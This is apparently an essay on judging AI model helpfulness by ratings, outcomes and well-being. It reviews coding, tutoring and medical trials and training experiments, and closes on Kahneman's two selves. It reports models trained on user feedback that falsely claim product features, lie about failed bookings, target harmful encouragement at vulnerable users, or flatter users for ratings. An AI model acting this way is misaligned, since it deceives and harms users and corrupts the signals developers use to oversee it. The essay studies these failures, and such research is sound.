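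People who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 units more than those who hadn't. The gap was at least as large in the hobby group (0.17), which served as the control, so it is not good evidence that the advice worked. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been both more likely to act on suggestions and more likely to feel better anyway.

In this trial, users' own judgment was a fair guide to the questionnaire results. When the researchers asked users whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers, in line with the questionnaires. This agreement is not very surprising, since both measures asked people about their feelings.

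The trial doesn't show whether the advice achieved its purpose. A person who wanted a new job or relief from back pain could have succeeded without much change in a general well-being score, and three weeks is too short for most career changes. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation could have helped or harmed people equally.

### Software developers and the clock

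*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured how long software tasks took with and without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of early 2025.

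The developers forecast AI's effect before each task and estimated it again at the end of the study. The table also includes outside experts' forecasts and the results of a second METR trial, which began in August 2025.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
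| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had taken about 80, which was only slightly less optimistic than their forecast.

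The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. This is hard to learn from experience, because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, a user who takes an assistant's advice never sees what would have happened without it.

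The developers recorded their own times, so the measure was not completely independent of them, though the researchers could compare a sample with screen recordings. It also left out effort, which the developers may have cared about. Some found work with AI less effortful, and many kept using Cursor, so they could have had a good reason to prefer it even if they were wrong about speed.

The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In an update on the second trial, METR (2026) concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the new data was very weak evidence of how much. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and many developers used newer tools such as Claude Code that can work on their own for longer. The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they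 might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would save him two of the ten hours, or 20%. If he leaves those four tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

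*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted large savings. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if those in the earlier trial had got the direction of the average effect wrong.

More recent estimates of the gains are much larger, but they rest on weaker methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive display of her data that would otherwise have taken days. The speedup would be real, but it would add little value if her project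 hardly needed the display and she wouldn't otherwise have built it.

METR also examined the seven people who reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and was confident that the gain was overstated in both. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, similarly found that results based on people's perceptions were more positive than objective ones.

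### Exams, profits and medical decisions

Measuring how fast people finish a task can also miss a loss that appears later. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with GPT-4, a model from 2023, in an ordinary chat window. Others used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group practised without AI.

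Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the control group. But students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had done any worse, and students with the hints thought they had done better.

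Such losses may also occur among working professionals. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. The mentor had no clear average effect on revenue and profit over five months. Results improved by about 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand, but fell by about 8% for those whose businesses had been doing badly.

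Both groups of owners asked the mentor for advice, so a developer could not have told from usage logs that it was harming one group. The average effect would also have misled a developer, because it combined one group's gain with the other's loss. Revenue and profit depend less on the owners' own judgment than satisfaction does, though the owners supplied the figures.

People can make bad medical decisions even with a good adviser. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people to work through written medical cases, naming possible conditions and choosing what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

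The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out important details and didn't reliably recognise the chatbot's correct suggestions. Their judgment therefore failed during the conversation, before they could rate it. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher score on medical knowledge alone would not have closed this gap.

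Across these trials, users judged results most accurately when the result was a feeling they could observe in themselves, such as the effect of advice on their mood. They were less accurate when judging required knowing what would have happened without the assistant, or having the expertise they had sought from it. Outside measures are most useful in these cases.

### Arguments against aiming for outcomes

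Someone still has to choose which outside measures to use. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five. An assistant could look helpful on one measure and harmful on another. Critics can fairly object that calling an outcome objective hides a value judgment, because choosing to count minutes instead of effort, or apologies instead of self-respect, involves deciding what is good for the user.

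The best reply is that every signal involves such a choice. A developer who trains on thumbs ratings has decided that approval at the time of the vote is worth pursuing, usually without having to defend the decision. A named outcome is easier to dispute. METR's survey separated speed from value, so METR could argue that speed was the wrong thing to measure. Developers can also report several outcomes side by side, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another.

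People want different things from the same help. One student uses an assistant to learn algebra, while another is training as a chef and only wants to finish the worksheet. An unaided exam is a good test of how well the assistant helped the first student, but by the same test, the help the second student reasonably wanted would count as a failure.

A developer can deal with much of this by asking users in advance what they want to achieve, then measuring their progress. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether an assistant carries out their requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The student may still say he only wants the worksheet done and regret it when the exam comes. But he can state his goal before he sees the finished answer, which makes it less vulnerable to present bias than a choice he makes while doing the worksheet.

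Outcomes, like regret, depend partly on luck, so a furious reply to one apology doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Random assignment spreads this luck evenly over large groups. If one kind of advice leads to a reconciliation in 65% of cases and another in 60%, a trial with about 1,470 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Larger groups don't help if one person's success comes at another's expense. A Kenyan shopkeeper who follows good advice may win customers from the shop next door, and a trial that measures only her profits will miss her neighbour's loss. Anderson and colleagues criticise satisfaction on similar grounds, because optimising for each user separately mostly hides effects on other people. The remedy is to measure those effects too, for instance by asking the friend how the quarrel ended or by comparing whole markets instead of single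 shops. This costs more and requires the consent of people who never chose to use the assistant.

A measure can also stop tracking the outcome it was chosen to represent. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code relative to how long the task was forecast to take. A company that counted lines would have seen a large improvement even though the work was taking longer. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lengthen code without making it do more, or lead people to split one contribution into several smaller ones.

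The same doubt applies to a much larger recent estimate. Kwa (2026) reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and infers that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation depends on each line being as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. Researchers' output may well have risen, but counting lines of code can't establish by how much.

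Trials usually guard against gaming by using measures the assistant has little influence over. Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly assigning whether AI was available, so nobody could inflate the results by dividing the work differently. Bastani and colleagues took the chatbot away before the exam. Practice scores alone would have made an assistant that handed out answers look like a good teacher. These safeguards make gaming harder but not impossible, since an assistant could still teach students only what the exam covers. Separate training experiments are needed to find out what happens when a developer rewards a model directly for outcomes.

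Finally, people may not welcome a result that somebody else considers good. An assistant might persuade a user to save a friendship that she had good reason to end. A developer might finish a task sooner without AI but dislike working that way. Some philosophers hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, but a company needs a stronger justification than this view to overrule its users.

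The most defensible use of outcomes is therefore to inform people's choices. An assistant could tell the student that those who practised with hints did better on their own than those who received answers, and then let him decide. Anderson and colleagues likewise want assistants to explain their objections and let users overrule them. This protects users' right to choose, but it gives up some good results that they would have been glad of later. It also means a poor outcome isn't always the assistant's failure, because the user may have understood the risk and sent the message anyway.

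## Training experiments and what models learn from each signal

Finding out how a reward signal shapes an assistant requires training one, which a trial of two finished assistants doesn't do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on two kinds of rating. One came at the end of the chat, and the other, a hindsight rating, came after the rater had seen what the customer's purchase led to.

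### Foresight, hindsight and false hopes

Liang and colleagues separate the chat, which ends at time k, from the N periods afterwards, when the user acts on what she has heard. Her utility is the discounted sum of the later rewards:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what she does, and r is how good the result is by her own preferences. The discount factor γ works like δ in the model of present bias. If γ is 0.9 per day, a regret a week after the chat counts about half as much as the same regret right after it. The sum leaves out how the chat itself felt.

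Nobody knows U when the chat ends, so a rater has to estimate it. The *foresight value* is the U that the user expects after the chat, based on beliefs that the assistant can influence. The *hindsight value* is the average U across outcomes simulated by a separate world model, which isn't given what the assistant said.

Suppose the user in the quarrel has a 20% chance of getting an apology if she sends her angry message. An apology is worth 10 to her, a lasting break is worth −10, and waiting is worth 0.

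| What the assistant tells her | Her belief in an apology | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest odds | 20% | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| That he will surely apologise | 90% | Sends it | +8 | −6 |

If training rewards foresight, the false promise scores 8 points higher than the honest answer. If it rewards hindsight, the promise scores 6 points lower, because it leads her to send the message without making an apology more likely.

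This holds even if the world model is somewhat wrong. If it estimated a 30% chance of an apology, the promise would still score −4. But if it estimated 60%, the promise would score +2, and training would favour bad advice. The assistant can learn to exploit such errors in the world model, though it can't cause them by persuasion.

Liang and colleagues also proved that looking further ahead reduces the maximum error when comparing two assistants. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1 per period, the comparison can be wrong by up to 9 if it stops at the first period, and by up to about 0.4 if it covers 30 more. The proof assumes the user's preferences are fixed. An assistant could still raise its score by changing what the user wants, as a month with a warm chatbot seems to do. The raters saw the chat as well as the outcome, so charm might still have raised their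 ratings.

### The shopping experiment

In the main task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant can read each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of chats. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each assistant, starting from a small Llama 2 (2023) or Llama 3 (2024) model.

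"True utility" was defined as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that lacked the required feature. If they bought a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $1,000 scored 0.67.

With simulated customers, the Llama 2 assistant trained on immediate ratings received an almost perfect average rating (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but had a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight training produced a lower rating (0.41) but a higher true utility (0.18). True utility was 0.12 when the assistant's own weaker model simulated the outcomes, so most of the benefit remained with a less accurate world model.

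Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 assistants with 200 people, 100 per assistant. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed, and read replies the assistant had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

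| Measure | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The gap between the immediate ratings is well within the margin of error, which is about 0.28 for groups of this size. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. But immediate ratings did track true utility among customers of the hindsight-trained assistant, probably because it had told them what they were buying. The usefulness of early ratings therefore depends partly on how honest the assistant is, and training on them can make it less honest.

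A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what the standard training had taught the Llama 3 assistant to say about the cheapest product.

| What the product list showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

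Before training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to say a product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn little from the claim. The assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still largely tell the products apart, and that training had mainly weakened the link between what it could tell and what it claimed.

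Hindsight training also affected results outside shopping. On tests for invented facts, the original Llama 3 averaged 0.44, the standard version 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, but its setup favoured hindsight ratings. The models were small and are now old, and people read pre-written replies, whereas a real customer might have asked for more details. The researchers decided what counted as utility, so a customer who happily kept a television without 8K would still have scored −1. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing new, even if they had missed a suitable product, so the hindsight ratings could hardly penalise an overcautious assistant.

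Most importantly, the outcome was in the product list and available immediately. A simulator could only estimate how a friend would react to an angry message, because no list contains that outcome.

### Rewarding longer chats and simulated approval

Some developers were training for engagement before these experiments. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company wanted more new users to be active 30 days later. Measuring this takes a month, and each user has to keep the same chatbot throughout, so the researchers instead trained reward models on whether the user kept writing in the chat and whether she pressed a button to replace the reply.

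The chatbot stayed the same in every condition. It wrote four replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score from the reward model. The table compares the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot using none.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Chat length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply without replacing it | +3.6% | +24.7% |
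| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, with a margin of about 4.5 points for retention. If 10% of users would have been active at day 30, a 24.7% increase would raise that to about 12.5%. The reward model that lengthened chats the most had the smallest effect on retention, so a team whose commercial goal was retention would have chosen the wrong model by comparing chat lengths. Retention reflects decision utility, and Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the people who stayed were better off.

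Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars lengthened chats by 1.2%, which could be due to chance, while one that predicted whether it would get at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the models learned to encourage harmful plans when the simulated user wanted encouragement, and to report that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, a model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave harmful replies only to them.

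A live test like the one Meta ran on heart reactions could show a small average change even if a few users received much worse advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed this harm too. Williams and colleagues tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying to users about failed bookings and started talking them out of booking.

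The researchers wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiments show that training can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward the same behaviour.

### Persuasion, comfort and completed tasks

More recently, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One, a version of Llama, learned from the sales pitches that most of 20 simulated customers preferred. It then won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained model, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.41%. With a second method, which also taught it to predict the customers' comments, it won 55.9% of its contests and misrepresented the product in 2.60% of its pitches.

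The paper's headline result, a 6.3% gain in sales with 14% more deception, takes the sales figure from the first method and the deception figure from the second. The clearest harm came in social media posts, where the share of posts with false claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the other model, Qwen, but fell for Llama. The gain in persuasion also held outside simulations, with real people choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

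In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewarded a chatbot for a simulated user's mood. The simulated user, another language model, updated its emotion score on a 0–100 scale after each reply, and the final score was the reward for the whole conversation. The chatbot's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, and the gain in everyday conversation was smaller (37.8 to 62.1).

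This reward is the user's instant utility at the last moment, so a conversation in which the user's mood went 10, 20, 90 gets the same reward as one in which it stayed at 90 throughout. Training also moved the chatbot from offering solutions towards offering empathy. People who want comfort welcome that, but the user in the quarrel could end up feeling better without having resolved it.

Training on real results avoids this problem but has others. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the small model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week when it was trained only on purchases that truly matched the request. Almost all of the gain came from learning to complete a purchase. The model bought something in 19% of its test tasks before training and 99% after two weeks, but its purchases matched the request no better (67 before, 63 after). In the customer-service tasks, even training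 on true outcomes lowered the overall score. Kongsilp suspects that the model's abilities narrowed because the training examples covered the skills unevenly.

### Why late outcomes are a weak signal

Shopping results arrive at once and belong to a single purchase. Well-being a month later is much harder to learn from, first of all because any one assistant changes it so little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs this many people in each group:

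n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group. Comparing two assistants therefore takes about 12,600 people, or about 25,000 if half of them ignore the survey. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in how much users like an answer takes 63 people per group, and their ratings arrive the same day.

A large company can find 25,000 users. But the trial shows only that assistant A is better than assistant B, while training has to adjust millions of replies. Working out which reply deserves credit for a later result is the *credit-assignment problem*. Suppose the 300 replies that a user receives in a month together raise her well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. If they contribute equally, each raises it by 0.05/300. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size, detecting the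 effect of a single reply would take 90,000 times as many people as detecting their combined effect, or more than 560 million per group.

Reinforcement learning pools evidence from similar replies, so it needs far less data than testing each reply separately would. It still has to separate a faint effect from everything else that happened to the user that month. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer periods, so training tends to favour plentiful signals, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness. Williams and colleagues had a related problem when they extended their training to conversations of up to ten steps. Training became too unstable for the model to learn much more than it had from one or two steps.

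### Surrogates for late outcomes

One remedy is to use a *surrogate*, an early measure that stands in for a later one. Suppose that raising users' progress towards their own goals by one standard deviation in the first week raises their well-being at six months by 0.25 standard deviations. An assistant that raises early progress by 0.2 standard deviations should then raise later well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. A trial needs about 390 people per group and one week to detect the early change, compared with about 6,300 people per group and six months to detect the later one.

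The calculation works only if the assistant affects later well-being entirely through early progress. In the Turkish school trial, the ordinary chatbot could raise practice scores by supplying answers, which made those scores a misleading surrogate for exam scores. At Chai, chat length was a surrogate for retention, but ranking the reward models by chat length gave the wrong order.

Companies that recommend videos and products have met the same problem. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025) concludes that systems tuned only for clicks and viewing time often reduce users' long-term satisfaction and willingness to return. It recommends better surrogates, meaning early measures that predict these later outcomes. But training a system to raise a good surrogate can make it a worse predictor, because some ways of raising it do nothing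 for the later outcomes. A developer would have to keep running long trials on a sample of users to check that the surrogate still predicts them.

### Models that predict how a conversation will end

A developer can instead train or prompt a model to predict the eventual result from the conversation so far. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does this by simulation. For each possible reply, a language model simulates the user and continues the conversation for a few more turns. The reward is the average score of these continuations. The score combines task success with a model's rating of how well the assistant involved the user, minus a penalty for length.

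Under such a reward, a clarifying question can score higher than a complete answer. In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. A standard assistant guessed and removed common words he needed to keep. The trained assistant asked a question first, and its final code passed every test. A reward for helpfulness alone was higher for the standard assistant's reply, which looked more finished.

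Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the untrained model, and the work took 10.4% less time. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%.

These simulations cover only the next few turns and reward what the simulated user achieves within the chat. Extending them to the following month would require a model of the user's life. The review of recommendation systems reports correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 between simulated and real test results. That is encouraging for predicting clicks and purchases, but it is little evidence that simulations can predict effects on friendships.

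A predictive model can at least help with credit assignment. If V is the predicted final result, a reply's credit is any immediate reward r plus the change in the prediction:

credit = r + V(after the reply) − V(before the reply)

Suppose a lonely user's predicted well-being rises from 3 to 3.5 after a reply, and a contented user's falls from 8 to 7.8. With no immediate reward, the first reply earns 0.5 and the second −0.2, although the second user is still much better off. Rewarding the change removes the incentive to prefer contented users that a direct reward for later well-being would create. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) uses the same idea to improve an assistant's written instructions, with feedback on each turn and on the finished dialogue.

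V's weak point is its source of information. If it reads the user's messages, an assistant can raise V by making her sound hopeful. When she writes "I feel so much better, he'll definitely apologise", the prediction goes up and the assistant is rewarded that evening. This is the foresight problem again, except that the model's prediction is now too optimistic as well as the user's. The hindsight method avoids this by keeping the assistant's claims out of the world model's input, but a predictor that can't read the conversation can distinguish replies only by what the user does afterwards.

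### Comparing whole conversations

The third remedy is to ask raters which of two complete conversations was better. This can reward a reply that looks poor on its own but helps later, such as an early question or an unwelcome warning. It doesn't require simulating what happens later or having a theory of which turns matter.

A single verdict comparing two ten-turn conversations leaves it unclear which of the twenty replies decided it. Wu and colleagues object that methods that train on such verdicts learn from conversations as they happened, without estimating what each reply caused. A good conversation may contain a bad reply that the user corrected, and training will reinforce that reply along with the rest.

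The rater also judges the conversation from memory, so they probably neglect its duration and may give extra weight to a striking moment. If both conversations end on the night of the quarrel, neither contains the friend's answer. A developer could add it by waiting a week and showing raters what happened, which turns the comparison into a hindsight rating based on a real outcome. But one friend's answer depends mostly on luck, so the developer would again need thousands of pairs, and users willing to let strangers read how their quarrels ended.

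## Arguments over which self an assistant should serve

A developer can ask the user to judge the assistant's help on the night of the quarrel, or wait a week until the friend has answered. More data won't settle which judgment the assistant should serve, because two people can agree about everything the user felt, remembered and did, and still disagree about what was good for her.

Kahneman gave this disagreement its best-known form by distinguishing two selves. The *experiencing self* lives through each moment and can answer "Does this hurt?" The *remembering self* looks back over a stretch of life and can answer "How was your holiday?" The two selves are figures of speech. In the interview *Thinking about Thinking* (2011), Sam Harris asks whether the remembering self is just the experiencing self in one of its modes, and Kahneman replies, "Of course." The dispute is over which reports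 should count when what a person says at the time conflicts with what she says later.

### Moments against memories

In *Living, and thinking about it* (2005), Kahneman and Riis begin the case for the experiencing self by estimating how many moments a life contains. If a moment lasts about three seconds, a person has some 20,000 in a waking day and around 500 million in seventy years. Nearly all of them are forgotten, yet they are what the life consisted of. Kahneman and Riis give the example of a music lover who listens with delight to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disk makes a horrible noise, which he says ruined the whole experience. But he had already enjoyed half an hour of music, so the noise could ruin only his memory of it.

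Life evaluations also depend on how people habitually answer survey questions. The French report lower life satisfaction than Americans, and the gap is about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis doubted that the average French worker feels as bad as an American without a job. They noted that the French also rate their health as worse than Americans do, but live three years longer. Across 18 rich countries, people's average rating of their own health had no correlation with life expectancy. Kahneman and Riis had no proof that life satisfaction ratings are misleading in the same way. If they are, a developer who relied on them would mistake French users' lower ratings for a failure of the assistant.

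In 2005 the philosopher Anna Alexandrova objected that *objective happiness*, Kahneman's name for a measure that combines reports of moments by a fixed rule, leaves out what a person can learn only afterwards. Suppose the user felt triumphant while reading the angry draft, then discovered that she had misread the message that started the quarrel. She now thinks her triumph was worth very little, but the sum of her moments still includes it at full value. Alexandrova argued that this contradicts the main idea behind subjective measures, that the person herself has the authority to weigh her feelings.

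A defender of experienced utility can reply that later judgments are prone to memory errors. But a researcher could often tell such an error from a change of mind by showing the user the scores she gave minute by minute. If she revises her verdict because she had forgotten a pleasant half-hour, her memory was at fault. If she keeps her verdict after seeing the scores, she has changed her mind about the evening, and calling that a bias would need a further argument.

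Kahneman came to doubt that well-being could be judged by momentary experience alone. In 1999 he had treated life evaluations as flawed indicators of objective happiness. By 2005, he and Riis had dropped this view because memories guide decisions and people "care deeply about the narrative of their life". In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), he said that one reason he left the field was that people don't seem to want to maximise their experience; they want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives. He said much the same to an Israeli newspaper that year, in an interview that Mitrouchev quotes at length.

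Kahneman told Sam Harris that life satisfaction alone was no better than happiness as a definition of well-being. If two people are equally satisfied, but one is nearly always smiling and the other is mostly miserable, it seems absurd to ignore the difference. In 2022 he said that he had given up on happiness as the solution without adopting life evaluation instead, and that the problem had left him baffled.

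The argument from what people want also has a weakness. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan pointed out to Kahneman that people predict their feelings badly, so their goals may be a poor measure of their happiness. Not everyone puts life satisfaction first, either. When Dolan asked a few hundred students in London, about 40% said they would choose feeling happy from day to day over being highly satisfied with life.

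The best argument for serving the remembering self is that memories last. Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden suggested, in a passage Mitrouchev quotes, that a life could be a growing stock of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. On this view, a person can reasonably take a holiday partly to remember it. People also learn from their memories. In a study of holidays that Kahneman and Riis describe, remembered enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip, and enjoyment at the time did not. If an assistant gave a user many enjoyable evenings that she couldn't remember, she would have nothing to look back on or learn from.

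But memory isn't right just because it influences choices. In the cold-water experiment, most students chose to repeat the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues report that when a long and a short trial were instead described side by side, people almost always chose the short one. People no longer agreed with their memories once they could see what those memories would have left out. People also differ in how much they use their memories. Kahneman said that he almost never looked at old photographs and had little sympathy for the idea of reliving a holiday.

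He saw two ways of reconciling the selves and liked neither. People could make momentary happiness their main goal and be satisfied to the extent that they achieved it, but they would have to abandon everything else they care about. Or researchers could first rank whole lives, then rescale the scores for individual moments to fit the ranking. If aesthetic joy counts heavily in the ranking, each moment of it would get a higher score than the person gave it. The researchers would then be overruling her about how happy she was, even though they asked her because she was the authority on her own feelings.

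### Prolonging a procedure for the patient's sake

The two views seem to conflict directly in the colonoscopy trial. Doctors prolonged the examination with milder discomfort so that patients would remember it as less bad and be more willing to return if they needed another. Kahneman and colleagues state that patients would have preferred the doctor to take the instrument out.

A doctor who cares only about experience could still approve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the extra minute costs a patient 2 points of discomfort and raises the chance of a return visit by 5 percentage points, the uncertain difference from the trial. Another colonoscopy costs about 97 points. The extra minute then pays for itself if a return visit saves more than 137 points on average:

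0.05 × (137 − 97) = 2

If one return visit in a hundred prevents an illness, the gentler ending reduces total suffering only if that illness would involve more than 13,700 points of suffering. Two weeks of waking hours at a pain of 1 out of 10 add up to about that much, and bowel cancer is far worse. The sum of moments can therefore justify the gentler ending, as long as it counts the suffering the patient is spared years later.

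The two views lead to different decisions for a patient who will never need another examination. If only moments count, and she is unlikely to think about the procedure again, the doctor should remove the instrument at once, but if memory matters in itself, the doctor still has a reason to leave it in. Many people would find that hard to accept, because the doctor would be adding real discomfort to improve an opinion that has no further use. This suggests that the return visit is the main reason for leaving the instrument in in the original case.

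The researchers did not tell patients about the prolonged ending, which raises a separate question of consent. In ordinary practice, a doctor could say beforehand that holding the instrument still for a minute is slightly uncomfortable, but that people tend to remember the examination as less painful, which may make it easier to return. The patient could then choose for herself between a less painful experience and a less painful memory. The trial can't show whether patients would still remember less pain after hearing this explanation. If the effect depended on their ignorance, the doctor would have to decide whether a useful false impression was acceptable. In either case, a patient who asks how painful the last examination was deserves a truthful answer.

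### Warm endings to hard conversations

Suppose the user asks the assistant whether she was in the wrong, and it tells her that her message was cruel and that she owes her friend an apology. It could stop there. It could add that, as she mentioned earlier, she and her friend have made up after worse quarrels. Or it could tell her that she is one of the most caring people it has ever talked to.

Either addition would end the chat warmly and might improve her memory of it, but only the reminder about earlier quarrels is part of good advice. The reminder is true and gives her a reason to think an apology could work. The compliment has no basis and undercuts the criticism she has just heard.

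A conversation differs from the doctor's procedure because its result is largely what the user remembers of it. A patient's memory of the pain doesn't change what the doctor found, which is recorded in her file. But if a user remembers only the compliment, she loses the benefit of the advice. A developer could test for this by randomly varying the ending, then asking users the next day what the assistant had advised and whether they had done it. A warm ending would be hard to object to if it raised satisfaction and left recall intact, but it would be harmful if it raised satisfaction by making users forget the warning.

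Doctors and AI companies also have different reasons for wanting people to return. A doctor wants a patient back for another examination because it might catch a specific illness. A user may benefit similarly from returning to an assistant that is teaching her to manage panic attacks, but in many cases the company has more to gain from her next visit than she does.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. One common idea is that it bypasses a person's judgment instead of engaging it. This definition is too broad on its own, since a doctor's gentle voice also calms a patient without giving her a reason to be calm. It helps to ask how the person would react if she knew what the other party was doing and why. Most users would not mind learning that an assistant had ended on an encouraging fact so that they would feel able to ring their friend, but they would probably mind learning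 that it had praised them to get a higher rating. They would object even more to the emotional appeals that some companion apps make when users say goodbye.

This test isn't perfect, because a lonely user may accept an appeal that most people would resent. It also applies to only one ending at a time, whereas training searches through millions for whatever raises a score. A developer can reduce that danger by allowing kind endings without rewarding the assistant for the rating they produce.

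### Goods that neither self may notice

Both selves report on how things seem to the person. *Hedonism*, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter for well-being, has difficulty with cases in which things are not as they seem. In the classic example, Robert Nozick's experience machine would give a person any pleasures she liked while she floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse it. According to Mitrouchev, he gave three reasons: people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured for them.

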